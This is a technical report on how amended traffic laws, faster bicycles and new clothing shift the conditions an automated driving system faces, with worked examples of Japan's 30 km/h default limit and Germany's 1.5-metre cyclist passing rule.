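# How changes in traffic law, vehicles and appearance alter the conditions an automated driving system must handle

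## What an operational design domain is and how the world changes inside it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without human supervision. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. The term ADS covers only levels 3 to 5, according to the British Standards Institution's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022). Below level 3, a human driver remains responsible for whatever the automation cannot handle. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully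 autonomous vehicles* (2026).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the vehicle's work into four steps, which are sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 18 km/h. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, planning software uses that estimate to choose a path and speed, and low-level controllers carry out the plan. Much of the software between the sensors and the controllers consists of machine-learning models, whose behaviour developers fit to example data instead of writing it as rules. An early error affects later steps, so if perception misses the cyclist, prediction cannot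 estimate where the cyclist will be.

No developer can design and test such a system for every road and all weather, so each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces J3016's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A robotaxi service's ODD might cover mapped city streets, by day or night, in rain but not in snow.

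The operational domain is the set of conditions actually present where the vehicle drives, whether or not anyone designed for them. In standard 34503, on how to specify these domains, ISO (2023) distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the system, from the operational domain, which describes the environment in which people deploy it. ISO also separates the "target" operational domain, where the ADS will operate, from the "current" one, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place of deployment, so it calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

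### Where the question comes from

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, October 2020) is a short, early statement of the idea that a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) may change during the vehicle's life in ways that matter for safety. The white paper sets out what its six authors, from Austrian and German research institutes and companies, considered the main technical obstacles to highly automated vehicles. Sub-challenge 4.4 concerns changes in the ODD over the system's lifetime. They argue that even if a developer had captured every relevant object and its behaviour, the world would later change.

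Conditions inside an operational design domain can change for several reasons. Regulations and traffic rules change, bicycles become faster or more agile, and new objects appear on the road. People also look different when they dress for a sports or music event or wear face masks in a pandemic. Marko and colleagues add the arrival of automated vehicles themselves, because other road users may behave differently around them, much as the introduction of e-scooters altered traffic. Such shifts, they write, "can only be guessed a priori", so systems need adapting while they are in use. They also warn against assuming the worst about everyone, since too pessimistic an approximation could degrade a vehicle's performance so far that safety suffers again.

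The white paper is a statement of research needs and contains no measurements of these effects, so it establishes little more than that experts considered them plausible. It also describes the ODD as changing, when it should say that the operational domain changes. J3016 defines the ODD as a specification, which stays the same until the developer edits it. The claim about guessing is too strong for traffic law, though it fits clothing and bicycles much better. A legislature normally publishes an amendment before it takes effect, so a developer can read the text in advance, but the effect on how people behave remains uncertain.

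### Conditions in the world and data from the sensors

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) gives a more exact account using two distributions, or descriptions of how often each thing occurs. The ODD distribution covers conditions in the world in everyday terms, such as weather, road features and kinds of traffic participant. The sensor data distribution covers what a particular sensor delivers, such as pixels or clouds of laser points, together with the correct labels. It depends on the ODD distribution because a camera can only record what is there, so when the streets change, the pixels change too. The ODD distribution does not depend on the sensor data distribution, so the pixels can also change while the street stays the same, for example as a camera ages.

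During development, engineers have only a sample of either distribution, collected at certain places and dates. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two ways that sample can differ from what the vehicle later encounters. The first is distributional shift over time, in which conditions change after the training data is collected. Their examples are the seasons, ageing sensors, and cultural and technological change, such as fashion and new technologies. The second, which they call domain mismatch, comes from how people captured and processed the data. The developers may have used a different camera, relied on synthetic images, or collected too little data from the region where the vehicle will drive.

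A mismatch between the data and the place of deployment exists on the day of launch, so a careful comparison of the two can in principle find it beforehand. Shift over time may be absent at launch and grow afterwards, in which case no audit before launch will detect it. The two are not always easy to tell apart. A data set may lack e-scooters because it was collected carelessly or because it is older than the scooters, and the resulting error is the same. In the example Abrecht and colleagues give, a detector mistakes the rider for a pedestrian.

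A shift alone does not cause an accident. Abrecht and colleagues follow the causal model of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down. In this model, a circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, exposes a weakness in the system and produces an error, which may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour. Their example is a new road sign that orders drivers to stop. A network never trained on similar signs may fail to recognise it, and the vehicle may drive on. But if the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires a stop, the vehicle still stops and the error causes no harm. The number of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor measure of danger, though Abrecht and colleagues expect a steady supply of them to make wrong outputs more likely.

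### The kinds of shift

Let X stand for an input to some component, such as a camera image, and Y for the right answer to it, such as "cyclist". P(X) is then the distribution of inputs, P(Y) the distribution of answers, and P(Y|X) the probability of each answer given a particular input. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) differs between the data from development and the data in use. The kinds of shift differ in which factor of P(X, Y) changes. The definitions below agree with those of Hodge and colleagues and with the formulas in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025), which covers using one driving system in countries with different laws and customs.

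In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. New clothing can cause this. Images of pedestrians in an unfamiliar reflective jacket were rare in the training data, but the right answer is still "pedestrian". The system can still err because a trained model only approximates P(Y|X), and it does so well where it had many examples. Covariate shift moves the inputs towards places where examples were few. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

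Prior shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each answer, while P(X|Y), the look of each kind of object, stays the same. Other authors call it label shift or target shift. More electric bicycles in traffic would be an example, provided that each electric bicycle looks as electric bicycles did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thick frame tube is visible in 60% of images of electric bicycles and in 20% of images of ordinary ones. If 5% of bicycles are electric, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a bicycle with a thick tube is electric:

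0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

When the electric share rises to 30%, the same calculation gives about 0.56. The individual bicycles haven't changed, but the same image is now more likely to show an electric bicycle than an ordinary one, and a model that still uses the old frequencies will be wrong more often. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, describes how to recompute a model's probabilities by Bayes' theorem once the new frequencies are known. This method cannot help with a kind of vehicle for which the model has no category.

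Concept shift changes P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different right answer. In the strict definition, P(X) stays the same. An amended law can cause this overnight. If a legislature raises the minimum gap between a passing car and a cyclist from 1 metre to 1.5 metres, a street with room for a gap of only 1.2 metres looks the same as before, but the right decision changes from passing to waiting. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data, would miss this change because the inputs are familiar. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, since the relation between X and Y has changed in an unknown way. Changes of law are a partial exception because the statute sets out the new relation, though turning its words into driving behaviour still takes work.

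The type of shift an event causes, if any, depends on the component. The new passing distance changes nothing for a perception model, because the right answer is still "cyclist". The growth of electric bicycles is a prior shift for a model that classifies bicycles, but it can be a concept shift for the prediction step. If that step receives a rider's position and current speed but not whether the bicycle has a motor, and electric bicycles accelerate harder, then the same input will on average lead to a different future path as more riders use them.

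A single event can also cause several shifts at once. If a legislature allows electric scooters on the carriageway, they become more common there, which is a prior shift. P(X|Y) changes as well, because cameras now record upright riders among cars, where such figures used to be rare. If the law also gives those riders priority at certain junctions, the right decision in a familiar scene can change too. Hodge and colleagues make the same point with a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients, which changes both the inputs and their correct interpretation.

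The categories overlap even in theory. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that a single change can meet the definitions of both prior and covariate shift. For instance, if every image has exactly one possible answer, an increase in electric bicycles changes both P(Y) and P(X) but neither conditional distribution. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) goes further and holds that, under its assumptions, the two kinds of shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its exact type. That seems right for raising an alarm but less convincing for deciding how to fix the system. After a covariate shift the old training examples remain correct and the developer needs to add new ones, whereas after a concept shift some of the old examples have the wrong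 label.

### Leaving the domain and changing within it

Developers already deal with conditions a system cannot handle by checking whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) describes the surroundings with a set of attributes, such as road type and presence of pedestrians, each with a range of possible values. An ODD specification is a finite list of statements about these attributes, and the vehicle is inside the ODD if every statement is true and outside it otherwise. Shakeri's example has three statements: the road type is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Monitoring the ODD means checking the statements against current sensor values.

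Suppose a city robotaxi's specification contains the lines "no snowfall" and "cyclists present", the second meaning that the developers designed the system for streets with cyclists. When snow begins to fall, the first line becomes false and the system has left its domain. The check detects this, and the vehicle can carry out a planned response that ISO calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

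Suppose instead that over five years the cyclists in the city become faster. The line "cyclists present" remains true, and no other line mentions how fast cyclists ride. Shakeri proposes a basic "permissive assumption" that a specification permits all values of any attribute it does not mention. Shakeri notes that developers could adopt a stricter rule that restricts some or all unmentioned attributes. Under the permissive assumption, the vehicle is still inside its ODD by every test available to it, but its prediction step works from examples of slower riders. The same applies to a new style of jacket, and to an amended law unless the specification states the version of the traffic code.

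Limiting cyclists' speed in the definition of the operational design domain would create practical problems. The check would trigger only once a fast cyclist was already beside the vehicle, which is a bad time to begin an emergency stop, and in a city full of electric bicycles it would trigger constantly. ISO's scheme does include traffic agents among its attributes, and the extra condition may be worthwhile for some hazards, but there is no end to the conditions one could add. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and Abrecht and colleagues say much the same of the properties of the world that matter to a perception system.

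Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region within everything that could happen in the world, and what the trained model covers as a smaller region within the ODD. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD, but a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images lies inside the ODD and outside the model's coverage. Their diagram is static, but traffic changes over the years, and encounters the model once covered well move outside its coverage while remaining inside the ODD.

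This also weakens the evidence that a system is safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue for modelling a vehicle's operating domain as a distribution over scenarios, not merely a set of them, because the chance of failure depends on how often each scenario occurs. In their numerical example, a vehicle drives in the same city in winter and summer, with the same software and road network. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. If failures occurred only in adverse scenarios, and at the same rate in both seasons, the vehicle would fail about 36% less often per scenario in summer. A change from summer to winter would raise the failure rate by more than half, even though the possible scenarios are the same.

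Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then ask how much evidence a record of safe driving provides after such a change. They assume 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old, and calculate a deliberately cautious bound. With these inputs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as roughly 120 failure-free summer ones. The inputs are illustrative, and different ones would give a different figure. Weather statistics can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, but if cyclists have become faster or a new kind of vehicle has joined them, an assessor would have to justify the same belief about the new traffic before counting any of the old mileage.

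## Writing down what the system assumes about rules, road users and appearances

To judge whether cyclists have become too fast for an automated driving system, an assessor needs to know what speed its developers assumed. If nobody wrote that speed down, the assessor has nothing to compare with a survey that finds cyclists riding at 35 km/h. Near misses and crashes may still reveal the problem, but only after the vehicle has encountered it. The first task is therefore to keep a list of recorded assumptions, which are written statements of what the system assumes about rules, road users or appearances, each with a value and a source.

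### Rules, speed and clothing in the ODD standards

Developers already write an ODD specification, and two standards supply headings for it. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, drew on BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), or PAS 1883. Both sort operating conditions into scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the automated vehicle. BSI withdrew PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the replacement is a guide to applying ISO 34503, with extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

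The 2020 text covers traffic rules only in part. It requires a speed limit for every road type and has headings for regulatory signs, school zones, the side of the road on which people drive, and "regions or states". A developer could use these to record a default speed limit. The text has no heading for who has priority at a junction, how much room a driver must leave when passing a cyclist, or which version of the traffic code applies.

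Coverage of other road users is less detailed. The attributes for traffic are its density, volume and flow rate, the types of road user, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Speed is an attribute only of the automated vehicle, and clothing does not appear. In one of BSI's worked examples, a trial in a London park, the specification allows wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h, but describes everyone on foot or on a bicycle only as "vulnerable road users", with no limits.

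Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, summarises the activation conditions of Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a commercial system that drives in motorway traffic jams. It requires a German motorway with heavy traffic, at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel, and the car may go no faster than 60 km/h. Here too, none of the conditions limits how other people drive or what they look like.

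ISO leaves behaviour out of the ODD specification because it assigns the behaviour of traffic participants to scenarios, the descriptions of unfolding situations that developers use in tests. That division is sensible for testing, but it means that readers should not expect to find a cyclist's top speed in the ODD specification. BSI's 2020 text did let users add attributes, so a developer could include that speed in the specification. A separate list seems better. The vehicle must check a limit in the ODD specification while driving, with the difficulties described earlier, whereas engineers can compare an entry in a separate list with months of data.

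### Assumptions about how other road users move

IEEE, the international engineering association, covers this motion in standard 2846, published in April 2022. IEEE (2022), a presentation given shortly before publication, describes the method. The working group chose a set of common situations, such as following another road user, driving alongside one, or meeting someone who is crossing the road. For each situation and type of road user, it identified the properties of motion that matter for safety and stated assumptions about them. For a cyclist crossing the vehicle's path, for example, the assumptions include a maximum speed, turning rate and response time. For a cyclist riding alongside, they include a maximum sideways speed and acceleration.

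These limits are written as symbols, however, such as v_max in the speed assumption v ≤ v_max, and the developer must supply the numbers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed IEEE's steps to set numerical bounds for several driving scenarios. IEEE (2024) has since issued a recommended practice, number 3321, on finding and validating such values. Its summary also mentions updating them as a scenario unfolds, over seconds, which is a separate task from reviewing them over the years.

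IEEE's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour makes that review necessary, because it covers behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A speed pedelec is an electric bicycle whose motor assists up to about 45 km/h, against 25 km/h for an ordinary European one. In a town with no speed pedelecs, a cyclist riding at 45 km/h on a level path may be too rare to qualify. Once a few hundred residents own one, the rate becomes measurable and the developer has to raise v_max, even though the standard's wording has not changed.

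The 2022 standard now has an amendment, 2846a-2025. In a status report, IEEE (2024) described the draft as adding scenarios and types of road user. IEEE lists the amendment as approved, and its working group lists it as pending publication. The group also states that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope, so a developer can follow IEEE 2846 in full without recording whether the cameras can recognise a cyclist in a rain cape.

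UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, has a broader scope. It covers the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer must argue that the system is safe in its environment and choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim in the argument still holds. The standard does not set a maximum speed for cyclists or provide a list of garments. For a claim that the vehicle can turn safely across a cycle path, an obvious indicator is the speed of the riders on that path. When the measurements contradict the claim, the developer must revise the safety case.

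### Three complete entries

A useful entry records the assumed value, its source, the component that relies on it, a review date, and an observation that would refute the assumption. The source lets someone check whether the value is still current, and the component's name shows what to re-test if it isn't. The review date prompts a check of entries that nobody has been watching. If no one can think of an observation that would refute the assumption, the entry is too vague.

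The entries below are for an imaginary robotaxi service in a European city, and all the figures are invented.

| | Default speed limit | Fastest cyclist on a cycle path | Clothing in the pedestrian test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 50 km/h on urban roads with no posted limit | 35 km/h, exceeded by at most 1 rider in 1,000; median 19 km/h | Everyday summer and winter clothes, rain capes, reflective work vests and headscarves; together worn by at least 99% of pedestrians |
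| **Source** | National traffic code, text in force on 1 September 2026 | Radar measurements of 40,000 riders at 12 sites, May and June 2026 | Inventory of test set version 7; manual count of 10,000 pedestrians, March 2026 |
| **Component** | Planning (own speed) and prediction (speed of other cars) | Prediction, and the planner's check before turning across a cycle path | Pedestrian detector |
| **Review date** | 1 January 2027 | 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2026 |
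| **Refuted by** | Publication of an amendment that changes the limit or adds an exception | More than 60 riders above 35 km/h among 40,000 in a month | Other clothing on more than 150 of 10,000 pedestrians in a monthly sample |

The speed limit is the simplest of the three because it can be checked against a document. If drivers routinely do 60 km/h, the entry is still correct because the legal limit is 50, but a separate assumption about how fast other cars travel may be wrong. The entry needs both components because a new limit changes how fast the robotaxi may go and how fast the cars around it are likely to approach.

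The assumed cyclist speed determines how much of the cycle path the planner checks before turning. Suppose the robotaxi needs 4 seconds to turn across the path. A rider at 35 km/h covers about 39 metres in that time, so the planner checks that distance. A rider at 45 km/h covers 50 metres, and one who starts 45 metres away would reach the crossing point while the robotaxi was still on it. The threshold of 60 riders allows for random variation. If exactly 1 rider in 1,000 exceeds 35 km/h, the count averages 40 a month and should exceed 60 by chance in fewer than one month in 500.

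The clothing entry specifies a share of pedestrians to make the claim testable. No observation would clearly refute "the test set covers common clothing". For the monthly sample, people have to identify pedestrians by looking through randomly chosen camera images. If engineers sampled only the pedestrians that the detector had found, they would leave out those it missed because of their clothes.

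*A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, by Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, shows why the links between source, component and value are worth recording. They start from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which permits speeds up to 130 km/h, and derive a requirement to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In their simulation, a camera's detection range was 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres. They conclude that the specification for the camera-only car must restrict driving at night. If these links are recorded, an engineer who learns that the regulation has changed can find the restriction that depends on it.

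### Worst-case bounds and typical values

The number in an entry can be the most extreme value anyone thinks possible or a value typical of measured behaviour, and the two differ widely. IEEE's review of pedestrian research found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s on crosswalks, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection. In 3 seconds, a person covers 4.5 metres at the lowest of these speeds and 37 metres at the highest. A vehicle that assumed the highest speed for everyone would have to slow down for people standing well back from the road.

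The same trade-off appears when one car follows another. Suppose both travel at speed v, the leader brakes at a rate b₁, and the follower responds after t seconds and brakes at b₂, which is no greater than b₁. To avoid a collision the follower needs a gap of

v · t + v² / (2b₂) − v² / (2b₁)

The presentation cites a German regulation that allows developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN rule that counts braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, a follower that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs a gap of about 52 metres to avoid hitting a leader that brakes at 10 m/s². If the developer assumed that leaders brake at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap would fall to 27 metres.

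The excessive pessimism that Marko and colleagues warn against could make driving less safe. If an automated car doubles its following gap in dense traffic, other drivers may keep moving into it, and the car has to drop back each time. A car that brakes for every pedestrian near the kerb could likewise surprise the driver behind. The point at which caution becomes harmful probably differs between manoeuvres. IEEE argues against pure worst-case assumptions because human drivers don't make them either. For example, a driver does not normally expect someone walking along the pavement to leap sideways into the road.

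There is still a good case for wide bounds. Typical values come from particular places and years, and IEEE's review of 30 documents found gaps for some regions and some kinds of vulnerable road user. An average is also the wrong statistic for a safety limit, because many people exceed it. Even a strict percentile leaves many exceptions in a large fleet. If robotaxis meet 2 million cyclists a year and 1 in 1,000 rides faster than the bound, they will meet 2,000 such riders a year and need some way to avoid hitting them. Wide bounds also make sense because waiting a few seconds too long at a cycle path usually only delays the trip, while turning in front of a fast rider can kill the rider.

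A wide bound does make change harder to detect. If the entry for cyclists said 60 km/h, the typical rider could speed up by half and the entry would still hold. The example therefore records a median as well as a limit. The planner relies on the limit of 35 km/h, while engineers can detect a shift in the median long before many riders reach the limit. The width of the bound can then depend on the manoeuvre, with more margin where the vehicle can wait safely and less where stopping is a hazard.

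### What practitioners find hard, and what no list contains

Few developers seem to keep such a list. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about how they define the conditions for automated driving functions that use machine learning. Most worked for suppliers of sensor systems, four worked for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, and one worked for the Swedish road authority. Four of the interviewees then met as a focus group to confirm or reject the findings.

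The interviewees reported that colleagues often fail to label assumptions as such, so an engineer who later reads the requirements cannot tell facts about the road from guesses. A typical assumption was that a measured quantity changes linearly. The people who write the functions often take little part in defining the conditions, and when they discover during development that the conditions have changed, they often have no way to report it. Interviewees also knew of no accepted way to show that an ODD covers everything relevant. As a result, developers were overly cautious, starting with an ODD that was too narrow and widening it in small steps, which lengthened development and testing.

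Most of these interviews took place at a single supplier, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems are. They also predate ISO 34503, which may have partly resolved a complaint made by all 13 interviewees, that ODDs lacked a standard format. But a standard format does not ensure that people write down their assumptions, so undocumented assumptions are probably still a problem.

Developers make some assumptions without noticing. Heyn and colleagues point out that developers often set a model's operating context implicitly, by choosing the data for training and validation. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images has an uncovered face, the detector may come to depend on faces, although no engineer decided that it should and no requirement mentions them. Someone would have to suspect that faces matter before adding "faces are visible" to the list of assumptions. The same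 is true of many other regularities in the images, such as the outline of a winter coat or the posture of people on bicycles.

Developers can at least record where and when they collected each data set and how they selected the images. If the record shows that all the training images date from 2021 to 2023, a reviewer in 2026 will know that the detector was trained on nothing newer, though not which feature it depends on. Testing the detector on recent hand-labelled images is more informative, because a drop in accuracy shows that some assumption has failed, even when nobody can name it.

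## What a change in traffic law alters on the road

Checking an assumption about traffic law against the statute is easier than working out how an amendment affects an ADS. Some amendments place requirements on the vehicle itself, others lift restrictions on the people around it, and a new warning device may change only what the cameras record. The table sorts five changes by these effects. It leaves out laws that apply to the makers of automated vehicles and laws that allow e-scooters on the road.

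| What the law touches | Case and date | Part of the system | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own duty, with no new sign | Japan's 30 km/h default limit, 1 September 2026 | Map and planning; prediction of other cars' speed | Concept shift, immediate for planning and gradual for prediction |
| Distance when passing | Germany's 1.5 m in towns, 28 April 2020 | Planning; prediction of how others pass | Concept shift, if the planner used a smaller gap |
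| What cyclists may do | Stop signs as yield signs, Idaho 1982, Delaware 2017 and others | Prediction | Gradual concept shift, if riders change their habits |
| What pedestrians may do | Mid-block crossing in New York City, February 2025 | Prediction | Prior shift, if more people cross there |
| A warning device | Spain's flashing beacon, 1 January 2026 | Recognition of signs and devices; live map data | Covariate shift |

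One statute can belong in several rows. Delaware's 2017 act let cyclists roll through stop signs, and also required drivers to leave 3 feet when passing a cyclist and outlawed aggressive honking, according to Jackson, Barlow and colleagues (2024), in *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis*, a report for the US road safety agency. Washington, DC, passed a similar act in 2022 that also bans drivers from turning right on red. It is safer to sort a statute clause by clause, because an engineer who filed either act as a cycling law, relevant only to prediction, would miss a duty that binds the robotaxi.

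### A lower speed limit with no new sign

On 1 September 2026, Japan lowered the speed limit from 60 km/h to 30 km/h on ordinary roads that have no posted limit and no centre line, marked lanes or median. The government promulgated the amendment on 26 July 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's note on the revision, *生活道路の法定速度の見直しについて*. Police had already posted 30 km/h limits on many narrow roads, but the government judged it unrealistic to keep adding them across the country, so it lowered the default instead. Kasama City's leaflet for residents, *生活道路のルールが変わりました*, confirms that the change took effect on schedule. The affected roads make up about 70% of all ordinary roads in Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Lower Residential Road Speed Limit to 30 kph Tues* (2026).

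This change halves the correct speed from 1 September, but the road looks the same to a camera as it did on 31 August, and the sign-recognition software correctly detects no sign on either day. The change is therefore a concept shift for the planner and for any map that stores a limit for each stretch of road.

The exact wording of the amended order also matters. The Japan Times (2024) described the affected roads as narrow "community roads" in residential areas, mostly less than 5.5 metres wide. But Mie Prefecture's *Q&A 法定速度の引下げ* (2026) points out that the order does not contain the term "residential road", and that drivers should check for a centre line even where there are no houses. A posted limit still takes precedence, so a road with no centre line and a 40 km/h sign has a limit of 40 km/h. A developer who worked from the newspaper's description might leave the limit at 60 km/h on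 a wide, unmarked road between fields, where it is now 30 km/h.

On an ordinary road, the software must first look for a posted limit. If there is none, it must check whether the road has a centre line, marked lanes, or a barrier or median between the two directions. If the road has any of these, the default limit stays at 60. Otherwise, it is 30.

The default speed limit now depends on whether the road has a centre line. Suppose that a lane detector sometimes mistakes a long strip of crack sealant for a centre line. Before September 2026, that error might have shifted the car slightly to one side, but it had no effect on the default limit. Now it can make the car drive at twice the legal speed. Snow can cause the opposite error by hiding a real line, and the car would then drive at 30 where 60 is allowed. The detector's inputs and error rate have not changed, so a test of the detector alone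 would not reveal that one of its errors has become more dangerous. A map that records the line separately from the limit would catch many such errors, provided someone updates it when a road crew repaints the surface.

How much work the amendment causes depends on where the developer stored the old rule. If the planner reads the limit from a map, the developer can correct the map without changing the planner. If the planner is a model trained to imitate human drivers, it learned the old limit from thousands of recordings in which people drove at 40 or 50 km/h on unmarked roads. Those recordings still show the roads accurately, but the speeds in them are no longer the right ones to imitate.

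Other drivers may not slow down as soon as the limit drops. Suppose a robotaxi needs 4 seconds to pull out of a side street. In that time, another car travels 33 metres at 30 km/h and 67 metres at 60 km/h. If the developer cut the assumed speed of other cars from 60 to 30 km/h on the day the law changed, the robotaxi would check half the distance it checked the day before, although most of the drivers and their habits were the same. The Japan Times described making drivers aware of the new limit and getting them to comply as a challenging task for the police. Few people probably drove at 60 km/h on the narrowest of these roads even when it was legal, so the developer has to base its predictions on measured speeds rather than on either limit.

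### Passing a cyclist in Germany

German law used to require drivers to leave "sufficient" room when overtaking a cyclist but gave no figure, as a brochure from ASV Bremen, the city's roads authority, explains. An amendment that took effect on 28 April 2020 set the minimum at 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Novelle der Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung tritt in Kraft* (2020). The minimum applies to drivers of motor vehicles when they overtake pedestrians, cyclists or riders of small electric vehicles such as e-scooters (wording quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the parliament's research service, 2021). The paragraph of the law that contains this rule treats junctions separately, according to the text on the website of the town of Reinfeld (Stadt Reinfeld).

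The extra room has a large effect on an ordinary street. Let e be the distance from the kerb to the rider's outer edge, c the clearance, w the width of the car and L the width of the lane. The car then enters the oncoming lane by

e + c + w − L

Suppose a car 2.1 metres wide, including its mirrors, passes a rider whose outer edge is 1.1 metres from the kerb, in a lane 3.25 metres wide. With 1.5 metres of clearance, the car needs 1.1 + 1.5 + 2.1 = 4.7 metres, so it enters the oncoming lane by 1.45 metres. With 1.0 metre of clearance, it enters by 0.95 metres. Outside towns, with 2 metres of clearance, it would enter by 1.95 metres.

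If the oncoming lane is also 3.25 metres wide, the smaller clearance leaves 2.30 metres of it free, so an oncoming car as wide as the robotaxi could pass with 20 centimetres between them. The legal clearance leaves only 1.80 metres, which is too narrow for that car, so the robotaxi must wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. If the robotaxi drives at 50 km/h and the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, the robotaxi needs 3.6 seconds over the line to gain 30 metres on the cyclist. In that time, the robotaxi and an oncoming car at the same speed each travel 50 metres, so the robotaxi needs at least 100 metres of empty road ahead, plus a margin. If no such gap appears for 500 metres, it spends 90 seconds behind the cyclist on a stretch that would otherwise take 36.

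In lanes between 4.2 and 4.7 metres wide, a car can pass the cyclist without crossing the centre line if it leaves 1.0 metre, but not if it leaves 1.5 metres. Where drivers may not cross the line, the rule therefore changes the right decision from passing to waiting. An error of 20 centimetres in the mapped lane width could then lead to an illegal manoeuvre.

This example places the rider fairly close to the kerb. ADFC Berlin (2020), a branch of the German cyclists' association, advises riders to keep the end of the handlebar about 0.8 metres from the edge of the road and more than 1 metre from parked cars. At 0.8 metres, the outer end of a 60-centimetre handlebar is 1.4 metres from the kerb, and the car enters the oncoming lane by 1.75 metres.

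How far the car must move over also depends on where the planner measures the gap from. In 2003 a Düsseldorf court held that a cyclist needs at least 1 metre of space to allow for swaying and that the driver must leave 1.5 metres beyond that, according to the Saxon police's *Halten Sie ausreichend Seitenabstand!*. A rider 60 centimetres wide in the middle of the 1-metre space has 20 centimetres to spare on each side, so if the court's method also applies to the new minimum, the car must move over another 20 centimetres.

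The ruling also shows that the 1.5-metre figure predates 2020. DEKRA, a vehicle inspection company, told parliament before the amendment that courts already required this distance and that drivers often left less. A developer who had followed the case law did not need to change the planner. If a developer had read only the traffic code and taken "sufficient" to mean 1 metre, the amendment brought a concept shift on 28 April 2020, but the planner had already conflicted with court rulings for years.

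Whom the rule protects may also change. FUSS e.V. (2025), a pedestrians' association, published statements on a government draft that would remove e-scooters from the fixed minimum. Under such a rule, the legal gap would depend on whether the perception software had identified a bicycle or an e-scooter. A planner can treat the two alike under the 2020 text. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving 1.5 metres for both.

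### Rules that free other people to act differently

In 1982 Idaho became the first US state to let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, which means a rider who sees that the way is clear may go through without stopping. Jackson and colleagues record that Delaware followed in 2017, Arkansas in 2019, Oregon and Washington in 2020, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Utah in 2021, and Colorado in 2022. Delaware's law covers only roads with one or two lanes, and Colorado's has a minimum age of 15. The Arkansas law also lets cyclists go through a red light after they have stopped and yielded.

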